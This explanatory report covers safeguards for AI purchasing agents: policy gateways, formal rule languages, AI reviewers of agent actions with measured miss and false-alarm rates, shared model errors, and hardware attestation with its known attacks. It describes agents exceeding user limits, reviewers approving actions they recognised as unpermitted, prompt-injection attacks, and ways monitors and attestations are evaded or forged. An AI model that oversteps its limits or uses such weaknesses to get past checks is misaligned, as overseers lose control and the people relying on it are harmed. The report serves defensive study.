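The last two rows of the table show that a precise mandate can block purchases the firm wants, so the agent has to come back for a new one. If 3% of the day's orders fail for honest reasons like these, the buyer gets 150 requests. At five minutes each, they take 12.5 hours, more than two people can handle in six-hour days. Raising the price limit to $45 would let the $42 glove order through, but it would also let a dishonest supplier charge $7 too much.

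Someone must also collect the product codes and keep them current. None of the standard limits in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* or *Payment Mandate* can express "the cheapest suitable medium gloves", so the buyer has to decide which products are suitable before the agent starts shopping. The agent then cannot use a better offer that the buyer didn't know about. Letting the agent collect the codes would save time, but a false claim could then put the $95 gloves into the precise mandate too.

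## Rules checked by software before an action runs

Mandates cover only purchases, and the firm relies on suppliers and payment companies to check them. The firm can also run its own checks on its agent with a gateway, which is software between an agent and its tools that checks each action before it runs. A gateway can cover emails and stock records as well as payments.

### From tool call to decision

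An agent acts through tool calls, each of which names a tool and gives it arguments. To order gloves, an agent might call a tool named place_order with a supplier, a product code and a quantity. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on cloud servers, points out that a list of permitted tools is not enough, because the arguments can make a call to a permitted tool harmful. For example, a list that permits place_order allows an order for 400 boxes as well as one for 40.

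The gateway handles each call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call before it reaches the tool, and the agent waits.
2. It reads the arguments, including any nested inside other arguments.
3. It tests them against the firm's written rules.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

If the gateway blocks an order, the supplier never receives it. The agent gets the reason and can try again, perhaps with a smaller quantity.

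*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives the usual names for the two parts of such a system. An "enforcement point" stops the call, and a "policy decision point" tests it. Keeping them separate lets a firm use one set of rules for many agents.

### Three rules for the stockroom agent

In near-code, the firm's rules might look like this:

```
rule order_limit
  when  agent calls place_order
  if    cart total > $200
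  then  block

rule approved_supplier
  when  agent calls place_order
  if    payee is not on the supplier list
  then  block

rule repeat_order
  when  agent calls place_order
  if    same product, same stockroom,
        already ordered in the last 24 hours
  then  hold for the buyer
```

Checking the first two rules takes only the order and a list, but the third rule also depends on earlier actions. Suppose the agent misreads the stock records and orders the same $38 gloves every 17 seconds. Each order passes the first two rules, but the third holds every order after the first. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, has another rule of this kind, which can require a review of an agent's first payment under a policy.

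To apply the third rule, the gateway must record each order before it tests the next. It must also take the total from the cart that the supplier signed, not from the agent. Otherwise, an agent that reported $190 for a $1,900 order would get past the first rule.

### How Aegis performed

Yuan, Su and Zhao (*AEGIS*, 2026) built and measured a gateway of this kind. Before Aegis checks a call against the user's rules, it scans the text in the arguments for 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as a command to delete a table appended to an ordinary database query.

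Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, checking the firm's 5,000 daily orders would take about 42 seconds. Yuan and colleagues ran the gateway locally, so a gateway on a distant server would add more delay.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate it would hold 60 of the firm's orders a day. When Aegis holds a call, the agent stops all its work for up to five minutes while it waits for a person. The stockroom agent would normally place 17 orders in that time, and 60 pauses could add up to five hours a day.

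The false-alarm rate also depends on the agent's task. All six false alarms came from database queries that used the word OR, which also appears in a common type of attack. An agent that often searches for gloves in "medium OR large" could trigger many more.

### Known attacks and new ones

Forty-eight attacks are too few to establish a low miss rate. Even if they were a random sample, a gateway that missed 6% of all attacks would have a one-in-twenty chance of blocking all 48. But Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from documented techniques, which Aegis's patterns are designed to detect. Because Aegis's code is public, an attacker can also privately test new wordings against it until one gets through. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

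Aegis's sample rule for keeping a database read-only blocks any query that contains a word such as DELETE or UPDATE in capital letters. As printed, the rule would block a harmless search for orders with the status "UPDATED" but allow a lower-case "delete" command, which a database runs the same way as an upper-case one. Aegis's other checks might still catch that command.

Pattern matching did much worse in another test. A filter in *Governed MCP* (2026) takes only 7.5 millionths of a second per call, but on its own it caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts.

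*Parallax* (2026) describes a system whose first rules failed to protect files such as those storing passwords and keys. After its designers filled the gaps that testing revealed, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks with no false alarms. New attacks would probably succeed more often, since the designers had used the tests to improve the rules. A stricter setting blocked all 280 attacks but also refused 36% of harmless actions.

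*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, in which two rules were fixed in advance and tried on AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks and attacks built by other researchers. The first rule required any recipient or payee to appear in the user's request or the organization's directory. The second allowed risky actions, such as cancelling a payment, only if the request contained a matching word.

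These rules blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved changing or sending something and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. The share blocked ranged from 65.8% to 99.3% across AgentDojo's groups of tasks. Ali and colleagues replayed prepared tool calls instead of running a live agent, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would find another way after a refusal.

### Languages for writing rules

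The pseudocode above resembles AgentSpec, a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must ask the user before transferring money to anyone outside the family. Checks took on average 2.83 milliseconds for programming agents and 1.11 milliseconds for household robots. AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents.

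AgentSpec's checks are ordinary Python functions, so a developer can check for almost any condition. But no software can work out in general what such a function will do, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed until it lets through an order it should have blocked.

Cedar is a restricted language for writing rules about who may do what. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, developed it and uses it in AgentCore, a service for running agents. Cedar rules have no loops and cannot store information, so other software can translate them into logical formulas and analyze every request they could allow. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how this analysis finds rules that can never apply, rules that allow everything and rules that contradict one another.

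The analysis can also detect changes that loosen a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives bulk discounts on everything except limited editions. Someone narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the new rule is longer and looks stricter.

Rule systems also differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules. In AgentCore, the gateway blocks any action that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides any permission. AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. If the firm added a policy for repairs with a $1,000 limit but forgot to restrict it to repairs, the agent could spend $1,000 on gloves.

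Cedar cannot store earlier orders, so other code has to count them and pass the count along with each request. AgentCore customers could do this counting in their own code that runs before each tool call, a feature described in AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The policy engine in *Sapien* (2026) keeps track of earlier actions itself.

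Cedar's developers used a proof checker to prove important properties of the language's design. *Cedar* (2024) also reports that it ran far faster than OpenFGA and Rego, two other open-source languages for such rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues, 2024) reports that writing the proofs uncovered 4 bugs in the program that checks rules for mistakes, and that testing uncovered 21 more in various parts of Cedar. The proofs and tests make it likely that Cedar applies a rule correctly, but they can't show whether the firm wrote the right rule. If the buyer mistakenly sets a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, Cedar will enforce the $2,000 limit.

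AgentCore customers can also describe a rule in plain language and have software convert it to Cedar, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains. Such conversions can go wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 examples of sensitive files, some of its rules protected only those files. When they asked for a rule against unsafe pouring, the resulting rule banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. AWS runs its analysis on the converted rules, so it can find a contradiction but not a plausible rule that differs from what the customer meant.

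### Proving that a payment stays within limits

A correct check can be out of date by the time a payment goes through. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, addresses this problem for agents that control cryptocurrency wallets:

1. The software simulates the transaction and records what the wallet would gain and lose.
2. A solver, a program that searches for values that would break a rule, tests the result against the owner's limits. If it proves that no such values exist, the limits hold for every price within 0.5% of the current one.
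3. The software adds conditions to the transaction, such as the least that the payee must receive.
4. The wallet carries out the transaction and tests the conditions in a single step. If one fails, the whole transaction is undone automatically.

The check took a median of 163 milliseconds. The system prevented 131 of 140 harmful transactions or sequences and let through 117 of 120 harmless ones. A fixed list of allowed addresses and functions prevented 100 of the 140 harmful ones and refused legitimate exchanges that weren't on the list. Fifty of the attacks changed something after the check, for example by raising a fee. Simulation alone missed all 50, but the added conditions kept the attackers from gaining anything.

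The nine attacks that succeeded caused a small loss on each of many trades, so that every trade stayed within the rules. Only a cap on total losses limited the damage. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defense, and warns that the results don't predict how well the defense would work in practice.

In *Pay with confidence*, Duffy and Shadab (2026) describe a commercial system from their companies, Solv Labs and ICME Labs, that uses AWS's automated reasoning tools to test agent payments against a written policy. The tests and related checks take less than a second and the whole payment takes less than four, which is fast enough for an agent that orders every 17 seconds. The system produces signed evidence that it tested a particular payment against a particular policy, but not that the policy was correct or the purchase wise. It either allowed each reported payment or marked it for review.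 The software for refusing a payment had passed only unit tests, which check parts of a program in isolation.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent must supply a proof that each call follows the contract. A small program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

The delays in this table come from different tests, so only the large differences mean much.

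| System | What it can guarantee | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The rule runs before the action, though its check may contain mistakes | 1.1 to 2.8 milliseconds per check |
| Cedar | The same request always gets the same answer, and analysis can cover all possible requests | Far less than OpenFGA and Rego |
| Proof-Gated Signing | A completed transaction stays within the limits on the assets it tracks, even if conditions changed after the check | 163 milliseconds (median) |
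| Solv Labs' system | The payment went through a check against a specific policy | Less than 1 second |

### What written rules miss

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", from semantic rules, which depend on meaning. Software can check whether an action follows a structural rule, but only if it has every fact the rule needs. If nobody records approvals, for example, the software cannot tell whether the agent had one.

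"Buy suitable gloves at a reasonable price" is a semantic rule. The firm can replace "suitable" with a list of product codes and "reasonable" with a maximum price, but then it has the same problems as with a precise mandate. Without the list, the $38 gloves in the wrong size pass all three of the firm's rules, and so do the $95 gloves that the agent chose because of a false claim.

Semantic attacks also made up 82.1% of those that Sapien failed to prevent on AgentDojo. Most of them worked through text that the agent wrote, such as the body of a message. A rule can confirm that an email goes to an approved supplier, but not whether the agent agreed to a price increase in it. Some companies therefore add an AI reviewer to judge the content that rules can't check.

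Rules also go out of date. If the firm gives its agent a new tool for subscriptions, the three rules won't apply to it, because they cover only place_order. A gateway that blocks every call not explicitly allowed would stop the new tool until somebody wrote a rule for it. An existing tool can also change, for example by switching from cents to dollars. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes that the gateway keep a hash of each tool's approved description, which would reveal the change if the developer updated the description.

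A gateway checks only the calls that go through it. Ali and colleagues' design therefore gives the agent no passwords or keys for its tools. The gateway adds them after it approves a call, so an agent that tries to go around it cannot log in. This protection fails if the agent can also use a web browser and knows the company card number.

Even if the browser's calls go through the gateway, they may not contain the facts needed to apply the rules. An agent that shops through stores' ordinary web pages, as most on Forter's network do, may only tell the browser to click a point on the screen, without naming a supplier, a product or a price. To apply any of the three rules, the gateway would first have to work out from the supplier's page what the click will buy.

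## AI models that review other agents' actions

An AI reviewer can judge content that fixed rules can't. For example, it can check an agent's email to a supplier against the firm's instructions and block the email if the agent accepts a price increase the firm didn't allow.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code, which runs in a setting called auto mode. It checks programming work, but a reviewer for purchasing agents could use the same design. Anthropic reports that, in one internal case, the reviewer blocked Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an attempt to upload it to an internal drive failed. A fixed rule would have blocked this only if someone had thought of that site beforehand.

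### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the reviewer. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, Claude Code first applies the user's own fixed rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go through a review with up to two stages:

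1. A model decides whether to block the action, without reasoning about it first. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If it blocks the action, the model looks at the same text again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent that has made a bad choice can still write a persuasive reason for it. It also removes tool results, which may contain injected instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

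Removing the results makes some actions harder to check. If an agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the stockroom, the reviewer would likewise see a product code but not the supplier's page that gives the size.

An agent may also pass part of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts and instructs. Inside the sub-agent, those instructions look like the user's own, so a dangerous task would appear to have the user's permission. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts. It checks the sub-agent's actions as usual, then reviews the whole history at the end in case injected text has taken control of the sub-agent. If the reviewer finds a problem in this final check, the first agent still gets the results, but with a warning.

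When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, an unattended run currently continues without the blocked action, since nobody is there to ask. If the reviewer gives no verdict, the action doesn't run.

### Error rates in March 2026

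Anthropic tested the fast filter alone and then both stages together:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the employee wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also overrules some correct blocks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action.

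The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used them to tune the fast filter, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a big improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

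### What changed by August

Anthropic then worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates are not comparable with the 17% from March, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the earlier cases came from agents that were trying to help.

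Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But this is weak evidence for the reviewer, because the attacks hardly ever worked without it. With the checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access to the computer. OpenAI's Auto-review mode, which combines a reviewer with limits on what the agent can reach, reduced this to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

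Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time.

In the comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more than twice as common with manual approval as with auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and also scored how clearly the user had asked for the action. The gap appeared at every level of severity. However, Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions as suspicious, so the results don't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

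### A million actions a day

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. With the error rates from March, the reviewer would produce these results:

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 4,000 |
| Allowed | 17 | about 995,900 |
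| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 2% of the alarms are real. The fast filter alone would produce about 85,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 900 would be real.

If a person spent 30 seconds on each alarm, the company would need six reviewers, each working six hours a day. They would see about 48 false alarms for every real one and would soon expect each new alarm to be false. If they refused only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they would approve 72 of the 83 dangerous actions that the AI reviewer had correctly blocked.

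Returning most alarms to the agent is therefore safer. After a false alarm, the agent then usually has to make only one more attempt, and it asks a person only when it can't find another way to proceed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The agent could take 9,280 of them without review inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those cases and asked the user in three. At that rate, a million actions a day would produce 300 questions, which five people could answer if each question took five minutes.

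A larger share of alarms are real when problems are more common. If 5 of the stockroom's 5,000 daily orders are bad, an AI reviewer with the March error rates would stop about 4 of them and block about 20 good ones, so one alarm in six would be real. Human reviewers with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study would also stop about 4 bad orders but would block about 700 good ones. The comparison assumes that the AI reviewer would do as well on orders as on programming commands.

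The number of blocks doesn't show how well a reviewer works, because it includes false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But if a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 actions.

### When nobody states the limits

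OpenAI's test results for its own reviewer look as good as Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial actions in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of those caused by the main types of prompt injection they tested.

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when they chose tasks with unclear limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, without specifying which ones. Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because file edits, which made up more than a third of all actions that changed something, skip review. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that the test was deliberately difficult,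 so the results don't contradict Anthropic's figures from everyday work.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out why reviewers fail. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. For example, one user wanted to delete only their own files, but this limit was written only in the researchers' answer key.

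Yang and colleagues then added a sentence with the missing limits to each request and submitted the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses without limits | Misses with limits | False alarms without limits | False alarms with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models didn't solve the problem. For Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model from the same company missed slightly more. Knowing the limits also helped the agents themselves. When they repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none tried to exceed those limits.

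The added limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, but a real user would have to write them. The reviewers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 bad actions on three occasions, whereas a fixed rule would have given the same answers each time.

If a firm tells its agent only to "restock gloves", an AI reviewer has no basis for rejecting a box in the wrong size. If the firm gives exact product codes and a maximum price, ordinary software can check the order faster and more reliably. An AI reviewer is most useful for limits that people can state clearly but software can't easily test, such as "gloves that resist the solvents we use".

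The reviewer must also enforce limits when the harm from a breach looks small. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with stated limits, Codex's reviewer recognized that 30 medium-risk actions lacked proper permission but approved 16 of them anyway. In nearly all of these cases, it mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A reviewer could describe a $38 order for the wrong gloves the same way and approve it.

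### Results on payments

There is less evidence about payments, and it is less encouraging. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, an AI reviewer caught on average 26% of the problems and raised false alarms on 13.3% of harmless cases. At that rate, it would block 665 of the firm's orders a day. A simple pattern matcher in the same test caught 20% of the problems with no false alarms. The AI reviewer caught only 5% of the cases where the agent's reasoning didn't match the payment, because it saw the reasoning but not the payment. Auto mode's reviewer, by contrast, sees an agent's actions but not its explanations.

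Yang and colleagues also ran 36 banking and office-messaging tasks with injected instructions. Reviewers blocked legitimate actions at rates of about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

Ghosh used 120 scenarios to compare an AI reviewer with the solver-based check for cryptocurrency wallets. The AI reviewer prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for the solver-based check. But the AI reviewer recognized one kind of risky trade before any harm occurred, which a check of the trade's effects could not do.

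Ghosh also gave the AI reviewer a simulation of each transaction. The reviewer then approved 98% of harmless transactions instead of 85%, but it also approved all five attacks of one type, up from two. The simulations of these attacks looked harmless, and the circumstances changed afterwards.

Showing the reviewer evidence of what an action does can still help a lot if nothing changes between the review and the action. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each command in a sandbox and showed the reviewer its effects before making them permanent. In a test where the commands didn't reveal the harm, the rate of harmful outcomes was 62.7% with Claude Code's usual method and 6.9% with the sandbox method. The same substitute model was the reviewer in both cases. The firm can't try out an order this way, because the supplier may act on it immediately, but it could show the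 reviewer the signed cart and the product details.

### Delay and cost

AI reviewers are hundreds of times slower than most rule checks, which take a few milliseconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible "small impact" on speed and cost. Individual subscribers no longer pay for the reviews, but the reviews count toward usage for many business customers.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) tested a reviewer model that ran on a single graphics card. *AgentTrust* (2026) used a model to check actions that fixed rules had not blocked. *AgentBouncer* (2026) sent only critical operations to a model, while *StateMirror* (2026) tested general-purpose models that checked every action for invented details.

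| Test | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 seconds per step | Not given |
| *AgentTrust* | About 1.6 seconds per action | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues | 3.2 to 3.3 seconds per command (median) | About 2 cents per task |
| *AgentBouncer* | 48 seconds per task, with 7.8 reviews | 0.36 cents per task |
| *StateMirror* | 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action (median) | 1,900 to 19,200 tokens per action |

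*AgentBouncer*'s reviews increased the cost of a programming task by 38% and the time by 79%. A similar system that averaged 63.7 reviews per task more than quadrupled both.

At 3.2 seconds per order, one reviewer could check the firm's 5,000 daily orders in about four and a half hours. At 17.7 seconds, one reviewer would fall slightly behind, because a new order arrives every 17.3 seconds, but two could keep up. If each order needed one review at *AgentBouncer*'s average price, a day's reviews would cost about $2.30, compared with $1,680 for seven people. Time and cost are no obstacle in the stockroom, though they could be for an agent that has to respond within a second.

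### Shared blind spots

Two AI models may make the same mistake, especially if they come from the same company. The chance that both are wrong depends on their individual error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent and the reviewer each mistake large gloves for medium ones 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation ρ is 0 and both are wrong 1% of the time. If ρ is 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and the reviewer never catches the agent's error.

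*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared errors in 15 openly available models that judged whether statements were true. The judgments were read from each model's internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another way of reading the judgments it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A firm that buys its reviewer from a different company may therefore gain little protection unless that reviewer is also more accurate. The models judged fixed statements separately, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors could be more alike when one model checks another's work.

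*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, agents and their reviewers may share a growing proportion of their remaining errors.

The firm can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. It could ask both models whether the gloves are medium and, separately, whether they are not medium. If both answer yes to both questions, they have made at least one mistake in common. But if both consistently call large gloves medium, the firm can't tell from their answers that they are wrong.

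Different models can also fail together because they all lack the same information, and switching to another company's model wouldn't supply it. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions, and even the best-performing setup missed 29% of the bad ones when the limits were unstated.

### The dispute over automated oversight

These results give some support to people who object to having unreliable systems supervise other unreliable systems. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an individual's post on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that monitors built on the same models as the agents will share the agents' weaknesses. It predicts that agents will gradually learn to avoid detection while official reports show fewer and fewer problems. It also compares AI companies that supply both agents and monitors to the credit-rating agencies before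 2008, which took payment from the businesses they rated.

The post includes no measurements of agents learning to avoid their monitors. Its point about conflicts of interest is stronger, because Anthropic and OpenAI produced or commissioned the most favorable results for their own reviewers, and neither those results nor the less favorable independent ones come from a random sample of ordinary work.

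Emre Kazim gives the opposing view in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). As a co-founder of the AI-governance company Holistic AI, Kazim also has a commercial interest. Kazim argues that people can't follow millions of decisions and should instead set the rules and take responsibility for the outcome. One AI system would then monitor another within those rules, and people could inspect and reverse its actions. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action is acceptable.

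Separating the two jobs removes that pressure, but it doesn't make their errors independent. An unreliable reviewer can still prevent a lot of harm, as long as nobody relaxes other controls because of it. A reviewer that catches 83 of 100 dangerous actions is much better than none, but if a company then gave its agents ten times as many opportunities for dangerous actions, 170 would get through, compared with 100 before it had a reviewer.

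Combining an AI reviewer with fixed rules probably gives more independent checks than combining two models, because rules and models fail for different reasons. In *AgentTrust*'s main test, adding an AI reviewer to a set of rules reduced misses from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions one by one, but wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. An agent that can pay only through the firm's gateway can't send money to an unapproved supplier, even if the AI reviewer approves the payment.

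## Proofs that a computation was run as claimed

Suppose the firm rents its AI reviewer from a provider that promises to check every order with a large model. The firm gets back only "allow" or "block", so it might not notice if the provider saved money by using a smaller model or by approving everything without running any model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists smaller and more heavily compressed models among the substitutions that customers can hardly detect.

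The supplier has a similar problem with the firm's daily limit. It has to take the firm's word that the $250,000 isn't used up. The firm could show the supplier its accounts, but they would reveal what the supplier's competitors charge.

In both cases, one company wants evidence that a specific program ran on specific data, and the other wants to keep the program or the data private. The evidence can come from the hardware, a mathematical proof, or someone rerunning the program.

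### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory even the computer's operator is not supposed to read. The processor can then give an attestation, a signed statement about which program it is running. A provider could use one for the AI reviewer as follows:

1. The provider tells the firm the hash of the reviewer software, which checks the hash of the AI model before loading it.
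2. The processor loads the software into encrypted memory and computes its hash.
3. The firm sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the hash and the number, using a key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. The firm checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expected.
5. The firm sends the order over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, and gets the verdict back the same way.

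This protection adds little time or expense if the software is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that AI models on Nvidia's B200 chips ran 1–3% slower when well configured and 30–40% slower with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and did not measure how long attestation takes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), an academic study from ETH Zurich, found a 4–8% loss of speed on the older H100. An extra 3% would add about seven cents to the $2.30 that the firm might spend on a day's AI reviews.

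The firm has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, points out that the company housing the machine usually also runs the software the technology is meant to keep out. The firm therefore has to trust that company's staff not to tamper with the hardware, even though it doesn't trust the company's software.

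### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed

That trust matters more than many users had assumed. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, in which researchers used second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 to watch the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The same data at the same address always looked the same when encrypted, and the researchers used these patterns to extract the key that signs Intel's attestations. They could then sign a report for any program, and they passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work with no protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, to the same kind of encryption, which only a hardware change can fix.

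In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026) used a device built from $159 of parts on Intel machines to forge the attestation of a program they controlled. The device makes memory silently ignore some updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. It also interferes with protected programs on AMD machines. An attacker can install it in minutes and run the rest of the attack in software.

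Guards and locked server rooms make such attacks harder, but XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's system that needs no device. Malicious software that controls the host machine could read protected memory and forge valid attestation reports.

Intel and AMD don't promise that their products prevent physical attacks. A customer should therefore care where the machine is, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that anyone can run Google's published startup software in a basement and get an attestation that looks as if it came from a Google data center. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness that lets an attacker divert a connection from the machine the customer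 checked to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a company with no reason to cheat host the machine. A reviewer provider that runs its own servers has both the access and the motive to cheat, so its attestation is weak evidence that it used the large model. The same attestation from a big cloud company's data center is better evidence, if the firm can confirm that it came from there. Intel has published a format in which a data center can sign for the processors it controls, but the tools to use it had not yet shipped, according to the Ritual engineer's essay.

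### Proving a whole model run

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It doesn't depend on trust in a chip or its owner, only on the cryptography and on the software that checks the proof. To prove that the large model reviewed an order, the provider would do the following:

1. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A commitment works like a hash, in that the provider can't change the weights afterwards without changing the commitment.
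2. It runs the model on the order and records every intermediate result.
3. It expresses each step as an equation. For steps that are hard to write as simple arithmetic, it shows that each input and output appear together in a table of correct pairs.
4. It combines the equations using random multipliers that it can't choose. If even one equation is false, the combination will almost certainly be false too.
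5. It sends the firm the verdict and the proof, and the firm checks the combined equations against the commitment.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate result, in exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion recorded values for one long text.

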